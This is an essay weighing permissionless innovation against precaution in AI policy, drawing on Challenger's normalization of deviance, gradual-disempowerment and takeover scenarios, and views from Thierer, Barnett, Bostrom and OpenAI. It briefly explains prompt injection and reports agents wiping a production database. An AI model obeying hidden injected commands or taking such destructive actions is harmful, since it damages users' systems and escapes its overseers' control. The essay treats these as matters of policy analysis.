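# Permissionless innovation and the case for learning from step-by-step AI deployment

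## Two warnings about gradual AI progress and the policy choice behind them

Permissionless innovation is a policy default under which people may try new technologies without prior approval, and society deals with the harms as they appear. In artificial intelligence (AI), the debate over this policy is partly about what people learn as developers release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. Supporters, among them the policy analyst Adam Thierer, hold that society makes a technology safe by using it, finding its faults and fixing them. Critics answer that a release without a disaster can also make people comfortable with a risk that remains. The two sides disagree about whether a series of such releases shows that each step was safe or that people have grown used to the danger.

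The critics draw on two warnings. The first is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organization studies a danger sign and comes to treat it as normal. The second is the boiling frog, in which the public never reacts because the danger grows in steps too small to alarm anyone.

### Precaution and permission

The opposite default is the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording comes from a January 1998 meeting of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that a threat to people's health or to the environment calls for precaution "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Applied strictly, the principle lets a regulator hold back a product until its makers show that it is safe, whereas permissionless innovation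 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the product.

Many positions lie between the two. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living modified organisms, an importing country may refuse a shipment when the science on its risks is uncertain, but it doesn't have to. A government could also require approval for only a few dangerous uses of a technology, or require developers to publish test results without making them wait for a licence.

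Lawyers distinguish *ex ante* rules, which apply before a product reaches anyone, from *ex post* remedies, which follow a harm. For example, a restaurant must pass a kitchen inspection before it opens, and if a customer later gets food poisoning, the customer can sue and the city can close the restaurant. Permissionless innovation relies mainly on *ex post* remedies such as lawsuits and recalls, while precaution relies mainly on *ex ante* rules such as inspections and licences. Lawsuits and recalls work only if somebody recognizes the harm while it can still be repaired, and both warnings are about how people fail to recognize it in time.

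### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary and a backup, with putty in front of them to keep off the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so any damage to them was abnormal by the original standard.

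After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch. Thiokol's engineers concluded that small holes in the putty were focusing a jet of gas on one spot. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure. They now had an explanation, a predicted maximum and a safety margin of about five percent for damage that the design had ruled out. When erosion turned up on two joints in February 1984, the problem report cited these figures, listed no remedial action, and concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

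In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Only the backup ring held. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a launch constraint, a formal flag on a safety problem, and then waived it for every later flight.

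Here too the engineers concluded that the leak check before launch had used too little pressure to expose a bad ring, so they raised the pressure. But the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and these holes caused the erosion, as people at both organizations knew. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints went up in two stages, the share of flights with ring trouble there rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent, and by the end of 1985 successful flights usually had a damaged ring.

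Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that, in the thirteenth month of her work, she checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. She had chosen the case as an example of organizational misconduct, starting from the obvious reading that managers under schedule pressure broke the rules and gambled. The commissioners had made a similar mistake about waivers, for instance. They thought "waive" meant "ignore", but a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and approved an exception. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge every risk that remained after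 they had done what they could. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves drawn up the charts that declared the earlier damage acceptable.

Vaughan found in the files the same five steps repeated launch after launch: a sign of potential danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and the flight. Each review used what the previous one had accepted as its baseline. A safe return then became a precedent for the next decision, so the standard moved a long way without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

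She gives several reasons why nobody stopped it. The signals were mixed, since several clean flights might follow a damaged one, and once damage became frequent, its regularity made it look understood. Engineers had come to treat budget and schedule pressure as a normal part of their judgment, so compromising between cost and safety did not feel like a lapse. The agency's structure also hid the seriousness of the problem from people who knew it existed, because by the time a risk assessment reached the top review, day-long arguments and thick packages of charts had been cut to two pages and ten minutes.

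Vaughan's account is kinder to NASA than the Presidential Commission's, and parts of it are unconvincing. She argues that when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo, colleagues read the word as a bureaucratic category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. They may have, but in the same memo, which the commission reprinted in part, Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and described flying without fear of failure as a "mistakenly accepted" position. At least one insider, the Thiokol manager R. V. Ebeling, could see the drift. He thought the company should stop shipping motors, and admitted to the commission that he had not told the right people. None of this excuses the organization's judgment. If anything, it makes the warning harder to dismiss, because the standard kept moving even while individuals objected.

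The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and ring damage but compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and they saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission later included the undamaged flights. It found heat damage to the rings on three of the twenty flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. Earlier flights had already provided evidence of the danger, but nobody had drawn that lesson from the records.

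The problem returned after the Challenger accident. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam, too, had been coming loose for years, and days after the loss the shuttle programme manager said of it, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan's *System Effects* describes the same pattern. NASA had reformed its procedures after Challenger, but its safety offices still depended for money on the programmes they oversaw, and later budget decisions undid some of the improvements.

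All this is not enough to make a case for precaution, because NASA already had an *ex ante* rule. Every launch needed approval from a formal, four-tier review that was adversarial by design, and that review approved the damaged rings.

### The same drift in AI products

Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security on the blog Embrace The Red, applied the idea to AI products in the 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The essay is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing files. These models do not follow instructions reliably. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document and the model follows them when it reads the text. Rehberger therefore argues that products should treat all model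 output as untrusted and put security checks between that output and any action.

Rehberger argues that companies increasingly skip those checks because usually nothing goes wrong. A temporary shortcut works and becomes standard practice, and eventually nobody remembers what the safeguard was for. Vendors promote agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers. Agents have already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database by mistake, with no attacker involved. Rehberger writes that organizations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who recommended the essay that December, wondered whether anyone was going to care without a headline case of prompt injection doing real economic harm.

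The analogy fits, but less closely than it first appears. Rehberger gives examples of risky products but has no equivalent of the shuttle's flight-by-flight record, which shows the accepted limit rising. The essay also describes people cutting corners, and Willison describes the concept as organizations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols". Both are close to the explanation Vaughan had to reject. A closer parallel to Challenger would be a developer that runs every test its own policy requires, finds a worrying result, analyses it carefully, and approves the release because the previous model behaved similarly and caused no harm. A rule against recklessness would not cover this case, because no one in it is reckless.

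### The boiling frog

In the fable, a frog dropped into boiling water leaps out, while a frog in slowly heated water stays until it dies. Some experimenters in the 1870s reported that frogs stayed in water warmed extremely slowly, by about 0.002°C per second in one series, though Friedrich Goltz had found in 1869 that an intact frog tried to escape at 25°C. In a 2018 test that heated bullfrogs faster, in a dry container, all 15 normally hydrated animals climbed out, but 8 of 15 severely dehydrated ones stayed and died. The argument about people does not depend on how frogs behave, but anyone making it still has to explain why a society would fail to respond to gradual change.

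One warning comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Most writing on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, describes a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adds an "accumulative" hypothesis, which it compares to a boiling frog. Smaller disruptions build up and interact, each weakening society's ability to absorb the next, until a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

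Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible. Break-ins to household devices, which people first took for isolated crimes, have grown into attacks on power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually classify such problems as social or ethical risks of AI and treat them as local and recoverable. Kasirzadeh argues that this may be wrong because the harms worsen one another. An economic shock makes manipulation easier, and distrust makes a common response harder. She allows for partial recoveries, which would make the trend harder to see. The scenario shows how a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate its probability.

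*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies and governments without any sudden shock. On its account, these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, but largely because they cannot run without people. Labour receives around 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, so firms have to pay people and then sell to them. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind rivals that do not, and states that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to their citizens. No AI system has to rebel or even malfunction for this to happen, and each handover of work can look sensible to whoever makes it.

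Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the shift at first, and might fail to stop it even if they did. Rapid growth and apparent prosperity could mask it for a time, since people might get richer while losing their say over where the economy was heading. Voters who noticed could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from automation could spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. This is a stronger claim than the frog story, in which the frog could jump out at any moment if it felt the heat. It also rests on the large premise that AI will come to outperform people at almost every kind of work and keep displacing them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both papers, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that gradual scenarios of this kind share.

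In both warnings, a series of small steps ends badly, but the causes differ. NASA's engineers measured the damage, recorded it and discussed it at length, but they misinterpreted it, so better measurement alone would not have prevented the failure. In the accumulative scenarios, the harm may never be measured or recorded, because it is spread over many companies and years and nobody has the job of adding it up. An injured customer can sue the maker of a faulty agent, but it is hard to say whom a citizen would sue over a slow loss of influence, or when the injury occurred.

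## Adam Thierer and market-oriented writers on learning by trial and error

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He has argued for permissionless innovation for more than a decade, first on the internet and later in AI and robotics.

Thierer (2022) argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that designers cannot predict many of the ways in which a complex product will fail, especially in software that they keep changing. People discover the failures by using the product. Its makers then correct the design, and later versions are safer and usually cheaper, an improvement known as the learning curve. A rule that forbids use until somebody has proved the product safe prevents people from discovering these failures, so its makers cannot correct them.

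Learning by trial and error can fail even after people discover a flaw. In the Challenger case, engineers knew of the damaged seals, but nobody fixed the joint in time. Thierer's argument therefore also depends on something that forces people to fix known flaws, and he looks mainly to courts, recalls and professional norms for this.

Thierer draws on Henry Petroski, a historian of design who held that "the shortcomings of things are what drive their evolution". Petroski thought that made things are normally imperfect and that engineers often learn more from a disappointment than from a success. Thierer uses this to defend experiments that go wrong. His critics can use it too, because if success teaches little, a release with no visible failures is weak evidence that the design is sound.

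Thierer draws the history from J. Storrs Hall's 2021 book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, quoting its claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in American nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Technologies also stall because they cost too much or because few people want them, so slow progress over half a century doesn't by itself show that regulation was the cause. Learning to build something cheaply is also different from learning to build it safely. Passenger aviation fits the theory poorly, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, investigators study the serious crashes, and flying has become very safe with both in place.

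Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, has a better example of the benefits that prior restraint can block. Until 1989 the US government barred commercial use of the internet. A 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". The officials behind the rule probably meant well, but they could not have foreseen the shops, search engines and social networks that it was holding back. People could see what they had been missing only after the ban ended. This example shows lost benefits, but Thierer's argument also needs the claim that restraint reduces safety.

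Thierer supports that claim partly with a less noticed objection to precaution. Opponents usually complain that precaution is over-inclusive, meaning that regulators restrict products because of harms that never arrive. Thierer adds that it can be under-inclusive, because legislators who write a rule in advance can cover only the harms they have thought of. Suppose a legislature had drawn up a safety checklist for language models in May 2022, when his essay appeared. It might have covered biased output and leaks of private data, but probably not prompt injection, which Willison named only that September. A company could have passed every item and still shipped a product open to this attack.

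This argument is a stronger objection to fixed checklists than to *ex ante* rules in general. A kitchen inspector who misses one hazard still catches others. Rules can also require open-ended testing or quick reporting of anything unexpected, which helps find the surprises Thierer has in mind.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Most of the theory behind this comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. Thierer credits Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* as the inspiration for *Permissionless Innovation*, but Wildavsky had made the core argument nine years earlier. In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend risk-taking. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that first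 models are rarely reliable, and that a second generation cannot learn from a first that was never built.

Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a danger before it occurs, from resilience, the capacity to overcome it afterwards. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight but ample general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organizational capacity. In a broadcast interview, Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, he gave the example of AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy for a disease they didn't foresee, but a lively biotechnology industry was a great asset once it appeared. Marchant and Stevens, in *Resilience*, apply the idea to newer fields, including AI, where they find that risk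 analysis and precaution have both struggled because realistic risks are hard to predict.

Wildavsky's evidence is that richer societies are healthier. The American death rate fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, even as people adopted new machines and chemicals. In his 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman accepts the link on average but doubts that each further gain in wealth improves health. Relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than richer Nevada. Katzman also credits part of the historical improvement to sanitation, which is a form of large-scale prevention.

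Wildavsky still saw a role for prevention. In the 1979 letter he called for a balance, since relying on resilience for everything would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and he would have guarded in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. But a danger can be both extreme and very unlikely, and in the Social Thought interview he discussed such a case, the release of genetically engineered organisms. He said even the critics agreed that an accident was improbable, though it might be severe. He weighed that risk against large benefits within a couple of decades and favored going ahead.

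Katzman's review suggests that prevention suits familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and resilience suits unfamiliar ones, where prediction is hard. Neither strategy works well for a technology that is both unfamiliar and capable of catastrophe, because people don't know enough to prevent the harm and may not be able to recover from it.

### Courts, recalls and the cost of early laws

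In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) would begin with remedies that already exist. Injured customers can sue over defective products or broken contracts. Agencies can recall dangerous goods, and consumer protection officials can pursue companies that make false claims about the safety or fairness of their algorithms. He would supplement these remedies with "soft law", meaning informal standards, codes of conduct and audits that professional bodies can develop and revise without waiting for a legislature. One example is the voluntary AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Thierer grants that some further limits set in advance may become necessary, but he wants officials to use the existing tools first.

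Wildavsky had a low opinion of the American system of injury lawsuits. Katzman found this surprising, because compensation spreads the losses from a new technology and can make people more willing to accept it. Thierer departs from Wildavsky, his main source, by relying on the courts, and this is probably an improvement. But a court can make a company pay only what it has, and only after somebody has shown who caused the harm. Recalls, which work for faulty cars, don't work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies.

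In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier extend the learning argument from engineers to lawmakers. They argue that good policy comes from experience and that early AI laws cut the learning period short. Mistakes in a statute then persist because companies build their business around it and a compliance industry comes to depend on it. One state's mistake can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers put flame retardants in furniture sold across the country before their health risks were clear.

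Dickinson and Frazier take their AI example from bills in California and New York that imposed stricter duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The drafters assumed that only the largest models would exceed this threshold. Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to exceed it than the drafters intended, and they doubt that computing power is a reliable guide to danger. If they are right about that, the threshold can also miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

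Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI disputes to the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. A judge can apply old principles of defamation or negligence to a chatbot or a self-driving car, and a lawsuit can reveal facts about a failure that no legislator foresaw. If legislators do act, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless lawmakers renew it, a sunrise clause delays the law until officials have the expertise to enforce it, and a mandatory review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted.

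These safeguards weaken the case for waiting, since a law that expires by default is much less likely to outlive its usefulness. Dickinson and Frazier reply that politicians rarely have the patience to write such laws, which is plausible. They also assume that a bad law is harder to undo than a bad product, which is often true of consumer software but isn't true of everything a company might release.

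### Catastrophes that nobody survives

In the 2022 essay, Thierer reserves the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet this standard and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too. He also accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technologies outside warfare, but says most AI products are not comparable to a hand grenade.

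The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the underlying problem two decades earlier. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote, "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. Bostrom adds that people formed their attitudes to risk through disasters such as plagues, which were terrible but didn't wipe out humanity. Before the middle of the twentieth century, there were probably no significant existential risks that people could do anything about. Wildavsky's evidence of a century of falling death rates therefore shows that societies recover well from survivable errors, but provides no information about errors that humanity would not survive.

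Thierer may have already conceded the point, depending on how we read the "or" in his list. As written, a harm needs only one of the listed features to qualify, and extinction is both irreversible and catastrophic. His examples support that reading. Police profiling can wrong many people but doesn't threaten civilization, so it must qualify by being probable, tangible or immediate. By the same logic, a catastrophic harm should be able to qualify without being probable.

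Thierer can also be read more strictly. He says that governments should impose extreme controls *only* when a harm has such features, which makes them necessary but perhaps not sufficient. He also defends precaution for autonomous weapons because the catastrophic results of unrestricted use are "abundantly clear". On this reading, he gives up trial and error only for catastrophes that are already evident, not for disputed ones such as extinction through superintelligent AI. He therefore concedes Bostrom's principle, but the concession has little effect on AI policy until somebody settles the dispute.

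Thierer argues in the 2022 essay that it is not enough to suppose an AI system might be dangerous, and that "the critics need to prove it" with a cost-benefit analysis. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) adds that people often use terms such as "existential risk" too loosely to guide regulation, and that calling every new technology a catastrophic threat will numb the public to real threats.

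It is fair to ask critics of a technology to be precise about the harm they fear, but asking them to prove it is harder to defend. Thierer excuses developers from proving safety because nobody can foresee how a complex technology will behave, and critics cannot prove danger for the same reason. Wildavsky saw this difficulty in 1979: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He meant it as a warning, since theorists can imagine endless evils. But it also accurately describes the position of a critic who, like Bostrom, fears a catastrophe, because that kind of harm can be demonstrated only if it happens.

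Thierer's two standards can also conflict. Suppose a careful analysis put the chance that an AI system would kill everyone at one percent. That is nowhere near "highly probable", but one percent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer recommends would have to include them. The example shows that "highly probable" is the wrong requirement when the loss is large enough. It doesn't show that precaution is right, because nobody has a reliable figure for this risk.

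Thierer is more persuasive in the second half of his reply, where he argues that controls strong enough to rule out a global catastrophe could create grave dangers of their own. Bostrom would slow only dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but his later proposals include worldwide surveillance to catch anyone preparing mass destruction. Thierer argues that such a system could enable global repression and would still miss rogue governments. The monitors would also have trouble telling dangerous research from protective research, so they would discourage both. Enforcement between states could end in sabotage or war. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale.

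Thierer applies this reasoning even to autonomous weapons, which meet his own test for precaution. In 2022 he called precaution "the right default" for them. A year later he accepted that some precautionary regulation might be necessary, but he doubted that a ban would work and warned that a country that froze its own capabilities would be exposed to hostile countries. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning land mines. His exception for these weapons would therefore restrict them less in practice than the 2022 essay suggests.

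Thierer also cites Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end within the century unless the world united under one government with a monopoly on major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. But this comparison infers from one escape that the danger was never so great, which Vaughan's work warns against. Governments also negotiated treaties and sent inspectors rather than leaving nuclear weapons to permissionless innovation, and Thierer admits that nobody can say how much those efforts contributed to humanity's survival.

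Thierer's objections to global surveillance also don't apply to milder measures. A national rule requiring outside testing before the most capable models are released would need neither a world government nor surveillance of every laboratory. He has other objections to such a rule, mainly that it would slow innovation and miss unforeseen harms, but those are ordinary drawbacks to weigh against its benefits.

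### The 2026 superintelligence bill

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked it within days in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). By their account, the bill would pause AI development indefinitely and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor and control the technology. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also direct the administration to seek international agreements on AI safety standards.

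Thierer and Thielman argue that the measure would damage economic growth, national security and freedom of speech. They point to a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also argue that the measure contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals for the government to take half of the leading AI companies and spend the returns on public programmes, because a pause would shrink those returns. This isn't much of a contradiction, since a senator can want a smaller, slower industry and still want the public to own part of it. The investment figure matters because it indicates what a pause might cost, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

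The learning argument gives a better reason to worry about an indefinite pause. If developers are barred from building more advanced systems, the evidence for lifting the pause must come from theory and experiments on weaker models, and officials might never find it convincing. An indefinite pause is also open to Thierer's 2023 objection that no major power would hold back its own AI while rivals advanced theirs, and that a pause would therefore depend on agreements he considered unlikely.

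Thierer and Thielman treat the bill as a sign of a "new age of AI radicalism", because commentators and policymakers now discuss such ideas openly. But in an opinion article for The Hill, Thierer also complained that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster or at least without deliberate delay, "sometimes too casually dismiss legitimate concerns". His theory is compatible with measures milder than a ban, such as those calls to pace AI that would only add tests or a short wait between models. Developers would keep building and learning under such a rule, and they would have more time to correct the faults that each model revealed.

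## Accelerationists and AI developers on learning through release

Accelerationists and AI developers such as OpenAI share Thierer's central claim that people make a technology safe by using it and correcting what goes wrong, but the three apply it to different questions. Thierer argues about legal defaults and who should carry the burden of proof. Accelerationists argue mainly that waiting means more people die. A developer has to decide how to make its next system safe, and treats each release partly as an experiment. Someone could therefore agree with Thierer that no regulator should block a model and still think its developer ought to hold it back.

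### Lives lost to delay

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder" (Andreessen, 2023). He called the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and said it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. His main example is nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen thinks the failure to build on that scale may be the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He also says, without offering evidence, that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power.

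Andreessen's theory of learning is that sellers learn from markets. When buyers stay away, a seller either changes the product or goes out of business. This works for faults that buyers notice and dislike, but less well when an AI agent pleases its owner and harms somebody else. Andreessen lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names of a long campaign against technology, whereas Thierer recommends a government framework for managing AI risk. Andreessen's murder charge is also one-sided, because he counts the people who die waiting for AI but not those a hasty release might kill.

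### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Effective Altruism Forum, January 26, 2026) that aircraft, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because large numbers of people used them. Faults appeared under ordinary conditions, and engineers found remedies and included them in later versions. He thinks pauses and narrow laboratory experiments contributed much less, so halting AI would mostly interrupt the process that makes it safe.

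Barnett is right about the value of learning from use, but his argument has the same limits as Thierer's. Aviation also depends on prior certification, and society survived the failures in all five of Barnett's examples.

Barnett points out that language models have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is deceptive.

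The essay mainly argues against the view that preventing extinction outweighs almost any benefit of speed because extinction would also destroy an immense future. Bostrom once estimated that future at more than 10²³ lives. Barnett answers that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilization of its own, so the stakes are the lives of the eight billion people now alive. In the comments, David Denkenberger objected that this argument holds only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good as one run by people. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger thought that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would leave the stakes astronomical. The calculation below follows Barnett in counting only people now alive, and anyone who gives weight to later generations will accept longer delays.

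Barnett argues that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because "nearly a billion" people would die who might have been saved by faster medical progress. Each percentage point of extinction risk again means 80 million expected deaths. The United Nations projects 63.6 million deaths from all causes in 2026, rising to 73.7 million in 2035, according to yearly figures reproduced in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025).

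| | One-year delay, risk falls 10 points | Ten-year delay, risk falls 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extinction deaths avoided | 800 million | 80 million |
| Deaths from all causes during the delay | 64 million | 685 million |
| Risk reduction needed to break even, if AI would have prevented all those deaths | 0.8 points | 8.6 points |

"Nearly a billion" is therefore too high for a delay starting now. Projected deaths don't come close to that in any decade until the 2050s, when they total about 967 million. Barnett's conclusion still holds, because 685 million is far more than 80 million.

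The result depends more on how many of those deaths AI would prevent. In the table, AI prevents all of them, including accidents and murders. If earlier AI would have prevented fewer than about 12 percent, the ten-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes, even though it lowers the risk by only one point. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, argued that drug development is slow mostly for reasons other than a lack of ideas. He recalled that approval takes at least seven years or so, which means an AI that could invent the drugs in 2030 would have little effect on the medicines people take until the early 2040s.

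A lag like this doesn't by itself favour delay, because starting ten years later would still push every cure back by ten years. But if trials and factories are the bottleneck, fewer deaths depend on when AI arrives. Barnett accepts part of this, saying that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also needed a helium industry. He expects the larger gains to come from general-purpose AI agents.

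The result depends just as much on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low, and a risk below one percent cannot fall by a full percentage point. He also thinks delay would barely reduce it, because safety comes from use. If he is right, almost any delay is a net loss. If researchers can make real progress on safety before release, a year's delay is justified if their work lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, even assuming AI would have saved everyone who died that year. Resolving the trade-off therefore requires knowing whether people learn mainly from use.

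### Bostrom's brief pause

Bostrom (2026) has since examined the same choice, also for people now alive, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and could have about 1,400 with it if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 percent.

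This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, it is often best to wait, typically for less than ten years. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains little. Giving less weight to the distant future also lengthens the best delay in the basic model, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

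For many of these cases, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all mental work, and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Barnett expects people to learn little at that stage, when the system has been built but is not yet widely used. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the paper's narrow moral standpoint all things considered.

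### Whether speed helps people adapt

A reader who writes as titotal agreed with Barnett that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that rapid change is harder to adapt to. Titotal asked how fast AI progress should go, and Barnett did not answer directly. When another reader suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold while slowing language models, Barnett replied that general-purpose agents are risky for the same reason that they are useful.

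Learning from use is a good argument for releasing AI systems at some pace, but it doesn't show that the pace should be faster than it is now. A defender of acceleration could say that faster progress means more use each year, and so more faults to learn from. But some lessons take a fixed amount of time, however many people use the product. Courts need years to decide a case, and doctors need years to observe a slow effect on health. If two newer models replace the one in a lawsuit before the judge rules, the ruling may address a fault that no longer matters and none of the faults that do.

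### OpenAI's continuous world

In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, based a case for release on a changed view of how AI will progress. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, which developers could practice for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along it. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn about the next one from it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

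OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It hopes to learn how people misuse its systems, give society time to adapt, and spread the benefits. The company calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says some future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

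The page gives GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of the old, cautious approach, because OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in that decision and accused the company of rewriting history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports Brundage's view that OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in steps, with lessons shared at each one, was fully consistent with iterative deployment. Brundage also said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden leaps.

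Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the passage made concerns look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it developers would "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Brundage seems to be right about the history, since a staged release is a clear case of learning from one step before taking the next. His worry also applies to Thierer's demand that critics prove their case.

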